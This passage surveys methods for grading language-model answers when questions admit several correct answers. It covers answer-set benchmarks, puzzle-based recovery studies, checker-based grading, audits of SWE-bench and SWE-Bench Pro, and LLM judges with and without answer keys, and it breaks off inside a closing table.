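Pan and colleagues made ElephantBench from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They chose these pages because they contain more rare facts. A language model compared pairs of pages on related subjects and labeled each pair as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 conflicts. One model checked that the original pages supported each answer, and a search agent looked for independent support from authoritative sources. Human reviewers then read the evidence. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,094 questions.

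All three checks test only whether the listed answers are valid, not whether others are missing. This matters because one incorrect answer fails the whole response. Several published ElephantBench items ask how many people died in the 1918 flu pandemic. One key lists 20 million and 30 to 50 million, another lists 21.5 million and 50 million, and a third lists 50 million and upwards of 100 million. A response that gives the full range of published estimates would be more informative than any of these keys, but a judge given only two of the figures could fail it.

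A good response also may not need to repeat every reported answer. One item asks which city reports cite as Barack Obama's birthplace, and its key lists Honolulu and Mombasa. Mombasa comes from a debunked conspiracy theory. A model that answers only "Honolulu" has given the correct birthplace, but it would be scored as "partial recall". For questions like this, a complete list is useful only if the response also explains which answer is true.

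### Answer sets left open

Some questions have too many correct answers to list. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example *Name three cities in Europe*. Even if Europe had only 100 cities, there would be 161,700 correct sets of three. The paper proposes a separate class for "alternative-correct" answers and ranks them about as highly as an exact match.

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, handle such questions with a "flexible list", which is a pool of good answers and a minimum number that a response must include. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that someone might ask about an object seen through smart glasses. The grading criteria for 86% of them include at least one flexible list, and 49% also have a strict list in which every entry is required, such as the main ingredients of a dish.

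Suppose a flexible list contains seven dishes and a response must name at least two. An LLM judge checks whether the response meets that minimum, then gives smaller credit for each listed dish it names. GAMUT gives essential checks, such as the minimum, 60% of the total weight, valuable ones 30% and background ones 10%. If this list were the only thing graded, and the essential and valuable weights kept their two-to-one ratio, a response would score about 5% for one listed dish, 76% for two and 100% for all seven. The jump at two reflects the idea that a couple of good examples are usually enough.

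On a flexible list, a dish outside the seven doesn't affect the score, whereas under F1 it lowers the score. A response with two listed dishes and three valid unlisted ones has an F1 of 4/12 = 33%, compared with 4/9 = 44% if it leaves out the unlisted three.

The rule has two weaknesses. A response that names five valid dishes still fails the minimum and gets nothing for the list if none of them are in the pool, so the pool has to include the answers that people and models are most likely to give. A response also loses no points for an unlisted dish that doesn't contain the ingredient, unless the judge decides that the dish contradicts one of the checks. GAMUT measures completeness, so finding out how many of the extra answers are true would require a separate check.

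The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted only 4.1%, so most of its lost credit came from omissions. Chen and colleagues also compared two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which ranked all 14 models in the same order and gave scores within 1.8 points of each other. This agreement shows that judges can apply the lists consistently, but both used the same pools and would have missed the same valid answers.

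### When a model doesn't know that it should give a set

Set grading is fair only if the model can tell that the question calls for more than one answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a problem of this kind in SecEval, a multiple-choice cybersecurity benchmark in which 927 of the 2,189 questions have more than one correct option. The general instructions tell the model to "select the correct answers", but some questions are worded as if only one option is correct.

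SecEval gives credit only for an exact match with the full set. If the key is A and C, a model that replies "A" gets zero, just as it would for "B". Under F1, "A" would earn 67%. Berriche and colleagues tested ten models, eight of which gave answers that the grader could read. Those eight replied with a single letter on 10.1% to 33.0% of the questions with several correct options, which lowered their highest possible scores on the whole benchmark by 4 to 14 percentage points.

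The wording probably isn't responsible for all of those points, because a model may also give one letter when it recognizes only one correct option. The score doesn't distinguish between the two causes. Adding "select all that apply" to every question would remove most of the doubt, and stating how many options are correct would remove the rest, though that would also make guessing easier. With four options, there are 15 possible selections of at least one letter but only six of exactly two.

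Open questions can mislead a model in the same way. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" sounds like a request for one name. If a benchmark requires two, its instructions should include that requirement. Otherwise, the score will partly measure how well the model guesses the grading rule.

### Asking which answer the person wants

A rival proposal is that a model should ask which reading of an ambiguous question the person means, rather than list the answers. Someone who has just watched the 2016 film doesn't need to hear about the 1967 one, and a list of ten readings is tiresome. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model should ask for clarification when it knows the answers to two or more readings, answer when it knows only one, and abstain when it knows none.

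Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built a benchmark called RegretBench to test how well models do this. Each item has an ambiguous request and a list of possible intentions, one of which the program secretly assigns to a simulated user. The model can ask questions in its own words before it commits to an answer. Its reward is

reward = 1 if it identifies the right intention, otherwise 0 − cost of its words − penalties

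The penalties apply to unhelpful questions, among other things. Regret is a reference strategy's reward minus the model's.

Suppose a request has two equally likely readings. A model that guesses scores 0.5 on average, ignoring the small penalty for its answer. If a clarifying question lowers the score by 0.1 and always reveals the right reading, a model that asks scores 0.9. If the reference strategy is to ask, the regret for guessing is 0.4. Asking helps much less when one reading is far more common. If 95% of people mean the same film, a question can add at most 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 penalty. Ta and colleagues excluded requests where one reading clearly dominates, so their benchmark covers the cases most favorable to asking.

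RegretBench still needs a complete list. Its intentions come from existing datasets, and a program matches each of the model's questions to a fixed set of distinctions between those intentions. If the model asks about a real ambiguity that isn't in the set, the program treats the question as unsupported, the simulated user gives no useful information, and the model receives a penalty. This is equivalent to a false rejection, but of a question instead of an answer.

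The reward also requires the model to settle on one intention, so RegretBench can't show whether asking a clarifying question is better than giving two short answers and explaining when each applies. When a question has two readings, the short list will often be quicker for the person. Asking has a clearer advantage when there are many readings, or when each needs a long answer. It doesn't help when a question has one reading and several answers, such as which actors have worked with both Scorsese and Tarantino, because the person wants the whole list.

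### Whether a list can be known to be complete

The main objection to set scoring is that a list can rarely be shown to be complete. Tang and colleagues reviewed all 100 questions in AmbigQA-HQ by hand and still say they cannot guarantee complete coverage. Reviewers are also likely to overlook omissions, as the language models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* did. A long list can look more complete than it is, and a label such as "complete recall" may lead readers to think a model has given every valid answer when it has only matched the key.

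One reply is that a partial list is better than a single answer. If a question has five valid answers and a model gives all five, its F1 is 33% against a key that lists one of them, 75% against a key that lists three, and 100% against the full key. This argument is strong when the added answers are valid and the alternative is a shorter key for the same question. It is weaker when the alternative is to rewrite the question so that it has only one answer.

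Builders can also choose questions whose answers form a clearly bounded set. "Which countries share a land border with France?" is much easier to answer completely than "Which dishes use saffron?" Or they can tie the question to a source, for example by asking which actors a particular copy of Wikidata lists for both directors. The key is then complete by definition, but the benchmark tests how well a model can search that source rather than whether its answers are true. Researchers can even generate the facts themselves, so that every set is complete by construction.

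If neither option suits the subject, reporting precision and key recall separately is more informative than reporting F1 alone, because F1 doesn't show which of the two is low. Low precision may mean that the model was wrong or that the key was incomplete, and evaluators can find out by reading a sample of the unlisted answers.

Two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of how many answers are missing. Suppose one team finds eight valid answers and another finds six, with four in common. The second team found half of the first team's answers. If every answer was equally easy to find, its six answers are probably about half of the full set, which would then have about 12. Together the teams have found ten, so about two are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. For benchmark questions the estimate will usually be too low, because both teams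 tend to find the well-known answers and miss the obscure ones. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the list is complete, although a small one is a clear sign that answers are missing.

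## Experiments in which every correct answer is known

A program can compute every correct answer to a small formal puzzle and test each of a model's answers against the rules. Researchers can then measure correctness and coverage exactly, without relying on an LLM judge or on how many answers someone thought to list. They have used such puzzles to test whether models that give correct answers also find all of them.

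The same approach can measure how many correct answers a one-answer key rejects. Maze-Hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes, stores one shortest path for each maze, although some mazes have several. In *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that matched the stored path in 77.87% of the mazes. The network found a shortest path in 86.43%, so the key rejected about one in ten of its correct answers.

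### HypoSpace

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, applied this idea to problems that resemble scientific inference, where several explanations fit the same observations. They released the benchmark in October 2025 and presented a revised version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It has three tasks:

- **Causal graphs:** The prompt lists which variables change when someone disturbs one of them, and the model proposes a diagram of arrows from causes to effects. Suppose that disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing. Two graphs fit. Both have arrows from A to B and from B to C, and one also has an arrow straight from A to C.
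- **Block structures:** The model sees which squares of a grid are occupied from above and proposes a structure with no floating blocks. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid structures.
- **Boolean rules:** The prompt states whether each parent and their offspring have a trait. The model proposes a rule for the offspring, such as "the mother has it and the father does not", built from a limited number of logical operators.

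For each problem, a program lists all M valid answers and the model gives N responses. Chen and colleagues report three scores:

- Validity is the share of the N responses that fit the observations.
- Uniqueness is the share of the N responses that differ from every earlier one, whether or not they are valid.
- Recovery is the number of different valid answers divided by M.

Validity is correctness with repeated answers counted each time, and recovery is coverage. In most of the experiments N equals M, so a model that gives only correct answers and never repeats one scores 100% on all three measures.

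In the drinks puzzle, if the only clue is "Ben does not have milk", four assignments are valid. Suppose a model responds four times, giving one valid assignment twice, another valid assignment once, and an assignment in which Ben has milk once. Its validity is 3/4 = 75%, its uniqueness is also 3/4 = 75%, and its recovery is 2/4 = 50%.

### How much repeated sampling should find

A model can be right every time and still have low recovery if it favors one answer. Let p(h) be the probability that a single response gives the valid answer h, and suppose that the responses are independent. One response misses h with probability 1 − p(h), so all N miss it with probability (1 − p(h))ᴺ. The chance that at least one response gives h is therefore 1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ. Adding these chances over the whole valid set gives the expected number of answers found, and dividing by M gives

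expected recovery = (1/M) · Σ(1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ)

Suppose a model gives one solution to the drinks puzzle 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. In four responses, it has a 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99.2% chance of giving the dominant solution at least once and a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4% chance of giving any particular one of the others at least once. Its expected recovery is (0.992 + 3 × 0.344) / 4 = 50.6%, although its validity is 100%.

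| Responses | One dominant solution (70%, 10%, 10%, 10%) | Even spread (25% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 68.4% |
| 12 | 78.8% | 96.8% |
| 26 | 95.2% | 99.9% |

An even spread gives the highest expected recovery, but it doesn't reach 100% because independent responses sometimes repeat by chance. When N equals M and the valid set is large, the maximum is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A recovery of 60% in such a test would be close to this maximum.

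### High validity with incomplete recovery

The strongest models did almost perfectly on the smaller causal and block problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all had a recovery above 99% on causal graphs with six variables. GPT-4o, an older model, had a validity of 72.8% on the same graphs but a recovery of only 6.7%, because it kept giving the same few answers.

Chen and colleagues then gave the three strongest models larger problems, with 160 valid causal graphs or 125 valid block structures. Every response to these problems was valid, but recovery fell well short of 100%. On the hardest Boolean problems, validity fell too.

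| Model | Recovery, 160 causal graphs | Recovery, 125 block structures | Validity, hardest Boolean rules | Recovery, hardest Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4 | 57.7% | 79.2% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 68.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | not tested | 66.6% | 11.0% |

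The Boolean results show that validity alone can be misleading. GPT-4o and Llama had the highest validity of the five models, but they found less than a third as many valid rules as GPT-5. A model can have perfect validity by repeating one correct answer, and it makes more mistakes when it looks for new answers.

Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as "mode collapse", meaning that models keep returning to a small part of the valid set. They also warn that low recovery can have other causes. On the hardest Boolean problems, the weaker models mostly repeated themselves, while the stronger ones also proposed rules that broke the constraints or contradicted the observations.

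"Mode collapse" seems too strong a description of the results for 160 graphs. Even if a model were equally likely to give each graph, 160 independent responses would recover an average of 63.3% of them, less than GPT-5 and Gemini recovered. The responses were probably not independent. Chen and colleagues call them independent samples, but they also describe the model receiving its earlier answers in each task. The scores fit that second description better, since GPT-5 recovered 98.8% of the structures in problems with 27 valid ones, where independent sampling could average at most 64%. If the models could see their earlier answers, about 46 of GPT-5's 160 responses repeated a graph it had already given. That may be a failure to keep track of a long list rather than a strong preference for a few graphs.

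The Boolean scores also depend on which rules count as different. The program merges simple variants, such as "x and y" and "y and x", but it counts "x" and "x or (x and y)" as two answers, although they always predict the same outcome. In one problem with a single observation, 40 rules were valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 of them, Grok 4 found 22 and GPT-4o found nine. Two parents can have or lack a trait in four combinations, and the observation fixes the outcome for one of these. The other three allow only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different sets of predictions, so most of the 40 rules duplicate another rule's predictions. Counting them separately makes sense if each rule stands for a different biological mechanism, but makes less sense if the goal is to predict the offspring's trait.

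Most of the rules that the models missed were long. On the hardest Boolean problems, at least 96% of each model's valid responses used three operators or fewer, and no model found any of the valid rules with four or five operators. Many scientists would also choose the shorter of two rules that fit equally well, but someone who asks for every possible explanation needs the longer ones too.

### Temperature, larger samples and requests for complexity

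Chen and colleagues tried several ways to raise recovery on the hardest Boolean problems, including changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery was 46.0% at a temperature of 0.2 and 50.3% at 1.0. GPT-4o's was 8.6% at 0.2, 14.0% at 0.7 and 10.5% at 1.0. These differences are small compared with the variation between problems.

Tripling the number of responses didn't reliably help either. Recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini. Extra responses can't lower recovery within a run, because answers already found still count, so the falls must come from differences between the runs, such as chance or a change in the set-up. This test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of larger samples.

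A more targeted method was to prompt the models for rules with an exact number of operators, from the simplest to the most complex. This improved total recovery for four of the seven models, and Grok 4's recovery of complex rules rose from zero to 17.2%. But GPT-5's total recovery fell by 7.7 points because it had fewer attempts at the simple rules, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's total recovery fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. The method also divided the attempts by the number of valid rules at each level of complexity, which is known only if the valid set has already been computed.

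In a test with real data, Chen and colleagues used measurements of whether yeast cells survived when researchers disabled one or two of six genes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every Boolean rule that fit the data, while Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B found none. The test was only one problem, and few rules fit its data. The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

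### Newer models and human solvers

More recent models still tend to favor particular answers. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared 521 people with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The main test had 100 puzzles with three to eight valid solutions each, including mazes, arithmetic problems and partial Sudoku grids in which any one correct digit counted as a solution. Each model attempted each puzzle 100 times.

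Normalized entropy measures how evenly the correct answers were spread. It is 0 if every correct answer given is the same and 1 if all valid solutions are equally common. The 70-10-10-10 split in the drinks example scores 0.68. People averaged 0.82, Claude 0.48, Gemini 0.45 and GPT 0.29. On Sudoku, GPT scored 0.02, so it gave the same answer almost every time.

Neither more reasoning effort nor a prompt to answer like a person consistently made the models' answers more varied. The comparison with people needs care because it is between many people and one model asked many times. One person who saw the same Sudoku 100 times might also keep choosing the same cell. The comparison is still relevant when many people rely on the same model, because they will see less variety than if they had asked one another.

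### Why models favor one solution

When a model rarely gives a particular solution, it may be unable to find that solution, or it may find another one first. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, designed experiments to distinguish these explanations. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging in size from Qwen3-1.7B to gpt-oss-120b.

In one set of 72 puzzles, models had to match five items with five values, given a list of forbidden pairings. The other set had 48 logic-grid puzzles from the benchmark ZebraLogic. Hou and Tang removed clues until each had two, three or four solutions, and told the models that any valid arrangement was acceptable. They sent each puzzle to each model 32 times.

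Their main measure is breadth. If a puzzle has B solutions and q(w) is the share of a model's valid answers that give solution w, then

breadth = 1 / (B · Σ q(w)²)

Breadth is 100% when the valid answers are evenly spread and 1/B when they are all the same. For the 70-10-10-10 split, it is 1 / (4 × 0.52) = 48%, about the same as for a model that divides its answers equally between two of the four solutions. Unlike recovery, breadth doesn't keep rising just because a model gets more attempts. Breadth excludes invalid answers, so Hou and Tang report validity alongside it.

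All six models had a clear favorite, or default, solution. On matching puzzles with six solutions, a model choosing among them at random with equal probability would give its most common solution in about 26% of the valid answers over 32 attempts. The models' defaults exceeded that share by 28 to 47 percentage points. Any two models also had the same default on 63% to 91% of the matching puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

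Under a one-answer key, models that share a default answer would gain or lose credit on the same puzzles. Their agreement also wouldn't show that a puzzle had only one solution.

To find out whether the models could produce the other solutions, Hou and Tang added clues that left only one solution and asked again. For the matching puzzles, they ranked the solutions by the order in which a search through the items by name would reach them. On puzzles with six solutions, the three models they studied most closely gave the last-ranked solution only 4% to 10% of the time without the extra clues. With the clues, the models gave the required solution 95% to 100% of the time, whatever its rank. Extra clues make a puzzle easier, so this doesn't prove that the models would find every solution unaided. Simply asking for a different solution also helped. After one such request, four models had found,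 on average, 56% to 75% of the valid solutions.

### Search order

Hou and Tang suggest that models behave as if they search the possibilities in a fixed order and stop at the first complete solution. One of their logic-grid puzzles has two solutions: either Eric in the second house likes basketball and Peter in the third likes soccer, or the other way around. The prompt lists basketball before soccer. A search that fills in the houses from left to right and tries the sports in the listed order gives Eric basketball, and all six models usually did too. Reversing the list moved their answers toward the other solution.

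For the matching puzzles, the best predictor of the model's answer was a search that starts with the item that has the fewest possible values. In the drinks puzzle, "Ben does not have milk" leaves Ben with two choices and the others with three. If the drinks are listed as tea, coffee and milk, this search first gives Ben tea, then Ada coffee and Cy milk. A search in name order would give Ada tea, Ben coffee and Cy milk. Both solutions are valid, so the model's choice between them is evidence of which search its behavior resembles.

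Hou and Tang tested this explanation on 48 new puzzles, each presented in four ways, and recorded their predictions before running the models. Where the two searches led to different solutions, the fewest-choices search matched more responses than name order in every model, by 26 to 45 percentage points. Its prediction was the most common valid answer in 63% to 69% of all presentations, compared with about 21% for a random guess. The rule often predicts the default, but many responses don't follow it. It describes only what the models answer, so a different internal process could produce the same pattern.

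If the order of the search determines the default, changing that order should make the answers more varied. Hou and Tang tried this by either shuffling the presentation of the puzzle for each request or leaving the presentation unchanged and telling the model to search in a randomly chosen order. For comparison, they also asked models to pick a valid solution at random.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on breadth, matching puzzles | Effect on breadth, logic grids |
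|---|---|---|
| Shuffled presentation | +28 to +43 points | +13 to +31 points |
| Randomly chosen search order | +26 to +49 points | +11 to +44 points |
| Request for a random choice | −3 to +2 points | +1 to +5 points |

Shuffling raised Qwen3-1.7B's breadth on the six-solution matching puzzles from 41.2% to 76.7%, while its validity fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%. Changing the order kept validity within the limits Hou and Tang had set in 21 of 22 tests. Raising the temperature by 0.25 added only 2 to 7 points of breadth on the matching puzzles, and raising it by 0.5 left two models with almost no valid answers.

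Shuffling doesn't work on every task. When Hou and Tang had six models schedule meetings, most of the models favored the earliest possible time, and shuffling the participants and their busy periods didn't broaden the answers. Listing the candidate times in random order did broaden them, but for four of the models Hou and Tang couldn't rule out an unacceptable loss of validity.

Grading can also go wrong when every valid answer is known, because a program has to find the final answer in the model's text. In one comparison, models listed five answers with probabilities and a program picked one. An audit estimated that the program misread the two gpt-oss models' answers about 19 percentage points more often in this setup than under shuffled presentation. Researchers therefore still need to check that the program reads responses correctly.

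### From puzzles to factual questions

A model may be able to find correct answers that don't appear in its repeated samples. An answer with a 1% chance per response has only a 28% chance of appearing in 32 independent responses, even if the model would give it immediately when asked for an alternative. Researchers can test this ability by adding a clue that singles out each missing answer, as Hou and Tang did. Chen and colleagues didn't run this test on the missing causal graphs, so their results don't show whether the models could have produced them.

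On a factual question, the same kind of test also depends on what the model knows. Adding "in the 2016 film" to the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book* leaves only Scarlett Johansson, but a model can't work out her name from the clue and has to know it already. The puzzle prompts contain all the information needed to find every solution, so a model never misses an answer because it lacks a fact. A model's recovery on causal graphs is therefore little evidence of whether it could list every actor who has worked with two given directors.

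The number of valid answers differs too. The puzzles in Hou and Tang's experiments have two to six solutions, and they note that they haven't tested open-ended tasks, which may have many valid answers that nobody has fully listed. Many factual questions also have no list of options to shuffle, so even if a model has a default answer, researchers may have no equivalent of search order to change. They can still ask the model for more answers, but then they need a way to decide whether an answer outside the key is valid.

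## The case for checking answers instead of matching them

A checker can test whether an unlisted answer meets the question's requirements. Supporters argue that if a program can run such a test, every answer that passes should count, and nobody needs to list the answers in advance. For example, no key could hold every prime number above 1,000, but a short program can test any number a model gives. In the maze benchmark that stored one shortest path per maze, a program could accept all of the shortest paths by checking that a path is unobstructed and has the minimum length.

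Checking an answer is also often much easier than finding one. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even when the third is so large that nobody knows how to factor it. A benchmark with a checker can therefore include problems that its own builders can't solve.

### Puzzles that contain their own grader

In 2021, Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea. In *Programming Puzzles*, each puzzle is a short function f in the programming language Python, and any y for which f(y) returns True is a correct answer. The invented puzzle below asks for two whole numbers greater than 1, the smaller one first, whose product is 24:

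```python
def f(y: List[int]):
    a, b = y
    return 1 < a < b and a * b == 24
```

The answers [2, 12], [3, 8] and [4, 6] all make f return True, even if the function's writer never counted them. A key that listed only [4, 6] would reject the other two. The label "List[int]" restricts answers to whole numbers, and without it f would also accept [1.5, 16]. Schuster and colleagues therefore check each answer's type, and they set a time limit because some answers would make a function run forever.

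The collection had 397 problems at publication. Over 90% came with a solution, but grading doesn't use it. One puzzle asks for a piece of text that produces itself when run as code. The supplied solution had 88 characters, and the language model GPT-3 found one with five. A few puzzles are open problems in mathematics, including one whose solution would disprove the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. If the conjecture is true, that puzzle has no solution and nobody can score 100%.

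Some questions need rewriting to fit the format. For a shortest-path question, the puzzle's writer first computes the minimum length, and the function then accepts any path no longer than that. A question about how many items have some property becomes a request for the items themselves, because a function can test a list but could only compare a number with a stored answer.

Schuster and colleagues exclude challenges that depend on common sense or on knowledge of names and dates, because a program can't easily verify the answers. This rules out the question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* and most of the other factual questions in this debate.

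A function also checks only the requirements its writer coded. If the writer forgets one, the function will accept answers that miss the point of the puzzle. Schuster and colleagues look for such mistakes by automatically trying small whole numbers and common strings on each puzzle.

*Enigmata* (2025) applies the same approach to generated puzzles. Each of its 36 kinds of task comes with a program that checks answers against the rules. Thirty also have a generator with adjustable difficulty, while the other six use puzzles from existing datasets. One task is the game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, a player can answer 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 or (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. A checker accepts both, so there is no need to prove that a puzzle has only one solution.

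*Enigmata* validated all 36 checkers by hand, which was especially important because it also used their verdicts as rewards when training models. A checker that accepts a wrong kind of answer will teach a model to produce it, and will then give the model credit for it on the test.

### Tests that hide an answer key

Software benchmarks check answers with tests, usually taken from the project's own history. A developer wrote those tests to confirm one particular repair, so they may act like a fixed answer key by requiring details that another, equally good repair would lack.

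OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The audit found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of the original repair and rejected many working solutions.
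- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description never requested.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One task was to make a code-diagramming tool read type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name from the original repair that does not appear in the task. A solution that works but calls the function something else fails with an import error. In another case, the tests covered all three faults that the original repair had fixed, but the task description mentioned only one.

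The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which a model had often failed. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If the other problems were all sound, a model that passed all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so little room remained for measuring further progress. The faults remained even though three engineers had independently examined each of the 1,699 candidate problems from which OpenAI selected the 500.

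A hidden key also favors models that have seen it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software being repaired. A programmer who didn't remember it could have written an equally good repair and failed the tests.

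OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the others may contain further faults.

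The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. The audit also found tests that required the exact class names of the original code.

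Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro make tasks too easy. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models could not pass any of the broken tasks, scores could not exceed about 70%, so the top score must include passes on at least a third of them. Some tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers picked this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Memorized solutions and lucky guesses about unstated requirements could account for other passes.

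These audits are evidence against borrowed tests more than against checking in general. A test that enforces only what the task states has no hidden answer key. Builders can also add the missing requirement to the task, for example by specifying the function's name. Supporters of single-answer questions do the same when they add a year or a film to a question. In both cases, the drawback is that the model no longer makes the decision itself.

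### LLM judges with and without the key

For most factual questions, no program can test whether an answer is true, so an LLM has to judge it. If the LLM is given the answer key, it only has to check whether the response means the same as a stored answer, but without the key it has to work out whether the response is correct, which may require knowing the answer.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared models judging answers with and without the answer key. They measured each judge's agreement with the correct verdicts using Scott's pi, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On difficult mathematics problems, where a rule-based program supplied the correct verdicts, the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion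 parameters scored 0.97 with the key, so access to the key mattered far more than the size of the judge.

Chandak and colleagues also removed the multiple-choice options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two benchmarks of specialist knowledge, and had people grade the answers. Recent models given the answer key as graders agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Model graders without the key did worse, and over 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them came from accepting wrong answers.

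This is good evidence for matching when a question has one answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single answer, apart from differences in wording, which removed more than half of the questions. They state that the results don't apply to questions with several correct answers. The human graders also compared each response with the stored answer, so if a question with another valid answer had passed the filter, a judge that accepted that answer would have been counted as wrong.

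They give an example in which matching is harder than checking. Suppose a question asks for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a closed loop. Checking for a loop is simple, but deciding whether two large graphs have the same structure can be difficult. Matching could also reject a correct answer, because a graph can contain a loop without having the same structure as the stored one.

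### What a reference solution changes

In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an agent as a judge that inspects a model's code, runs it and sometimes writes new tests. They compared its verdicts with those of ordinary test scripts and sorted 3,267 disagreements by cause. The scripts were too strict in 36.0% of cases and too lenient in 27.0%. In another 32.8%, the grading software had broken down. In one of these, all 108 tests passed, but the script recorded a zero because it could not parse the results.

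Human reviewers sided with the agent in 98.6% of the 371 disagreements they reviewed, but they read the agent's reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. The "too strict" group also includes partial repairs that received no credit, so not every case in it is a valid solution that the scripts rejected.

Guan and colleagues then tested whether showing the judge the official solution would make it reject good alternatives. On repair tasks, seeing the solution lowered the judge's false acceptance rate from 14.3% to 8.7% and hardly changed its false rejection rate, which went from 0.2% to 0.3%. In one example, the judge recognized a repair as equivalent to the official solution when it could see that solution, but otherwise marked the repair down for leftover text in an unrelated test file.

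The result supports showing a judge one good solution as a guide, but it doesn't settle what happens to unusual solutions. Guan and colleagues used the test scripts' verdicts as the truth for this comparison, although their own analysis found that the scripts were often too strict. If the scripts rejected a valid repair and the official solution led the judge to reject it too, this would count as an improvement. The 0.3% shows that the judge rarely rejects solutions that pass the tests. The effect on valid solutions that fail them remains unknown.

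The official solution also did not help on every task. When models had to write tests instead of repairs, the rate of wrong acceptances was about 35% with or without it.

A rubric, a set of criteria that a grader states in advance, can guide a judge without tying it to one solution. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, argues that rubrics should remain the default for grading that others can audit. In examination law, an answer may legitimately differ from the reference, and the grader has to apply a stated standard and justify the result. A criterion such as "identifies a valid defense" allows several defenses, while "identifies self-defense" allows only one, as a fixed answer key would.

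A rubric may depend heavily on its stored answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that without the rubric, exam scores rose and judges disagreed more. With it, small judges gave the same scores as expensive ones. But the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect, so the result supports giving judges an answer key more than it supports using criteria that leave the answer open.

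### Judges on valid answers outside the key

The most direct evidence on unlisted answers comes from Feng and colleagues, whose annotators looked up the facts instead of comparing answers with a key. Building on their finding that judges score correct but unlisted answers higher when given retrieved facts, Feng and colleagues designed a grader called FactForm, which works in several steps:

1. A model searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short note on the facts.
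2. The judge compares the answer with the key and accepts a match without consulting the note.
3. If the answer doesn't match, the grader accepts it if the note supports it and rejects it if the note contradicts it.
4. If the answer is different from the key and the note doesn't settle it, the judge relies on its own knowledge.

A program turns the judge's choices into a score between 0 and 1 and lowers it if the answer contains a serious factual error. Feng and colleagues tested the finished method on 998 new answers, including 400 labeled by people. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that the dataset marked wrong were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marked right were incorrect.

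| Grader | Average credit lost by correct answers | Average credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the key only, yes or no | 19.8% | 2.7% |
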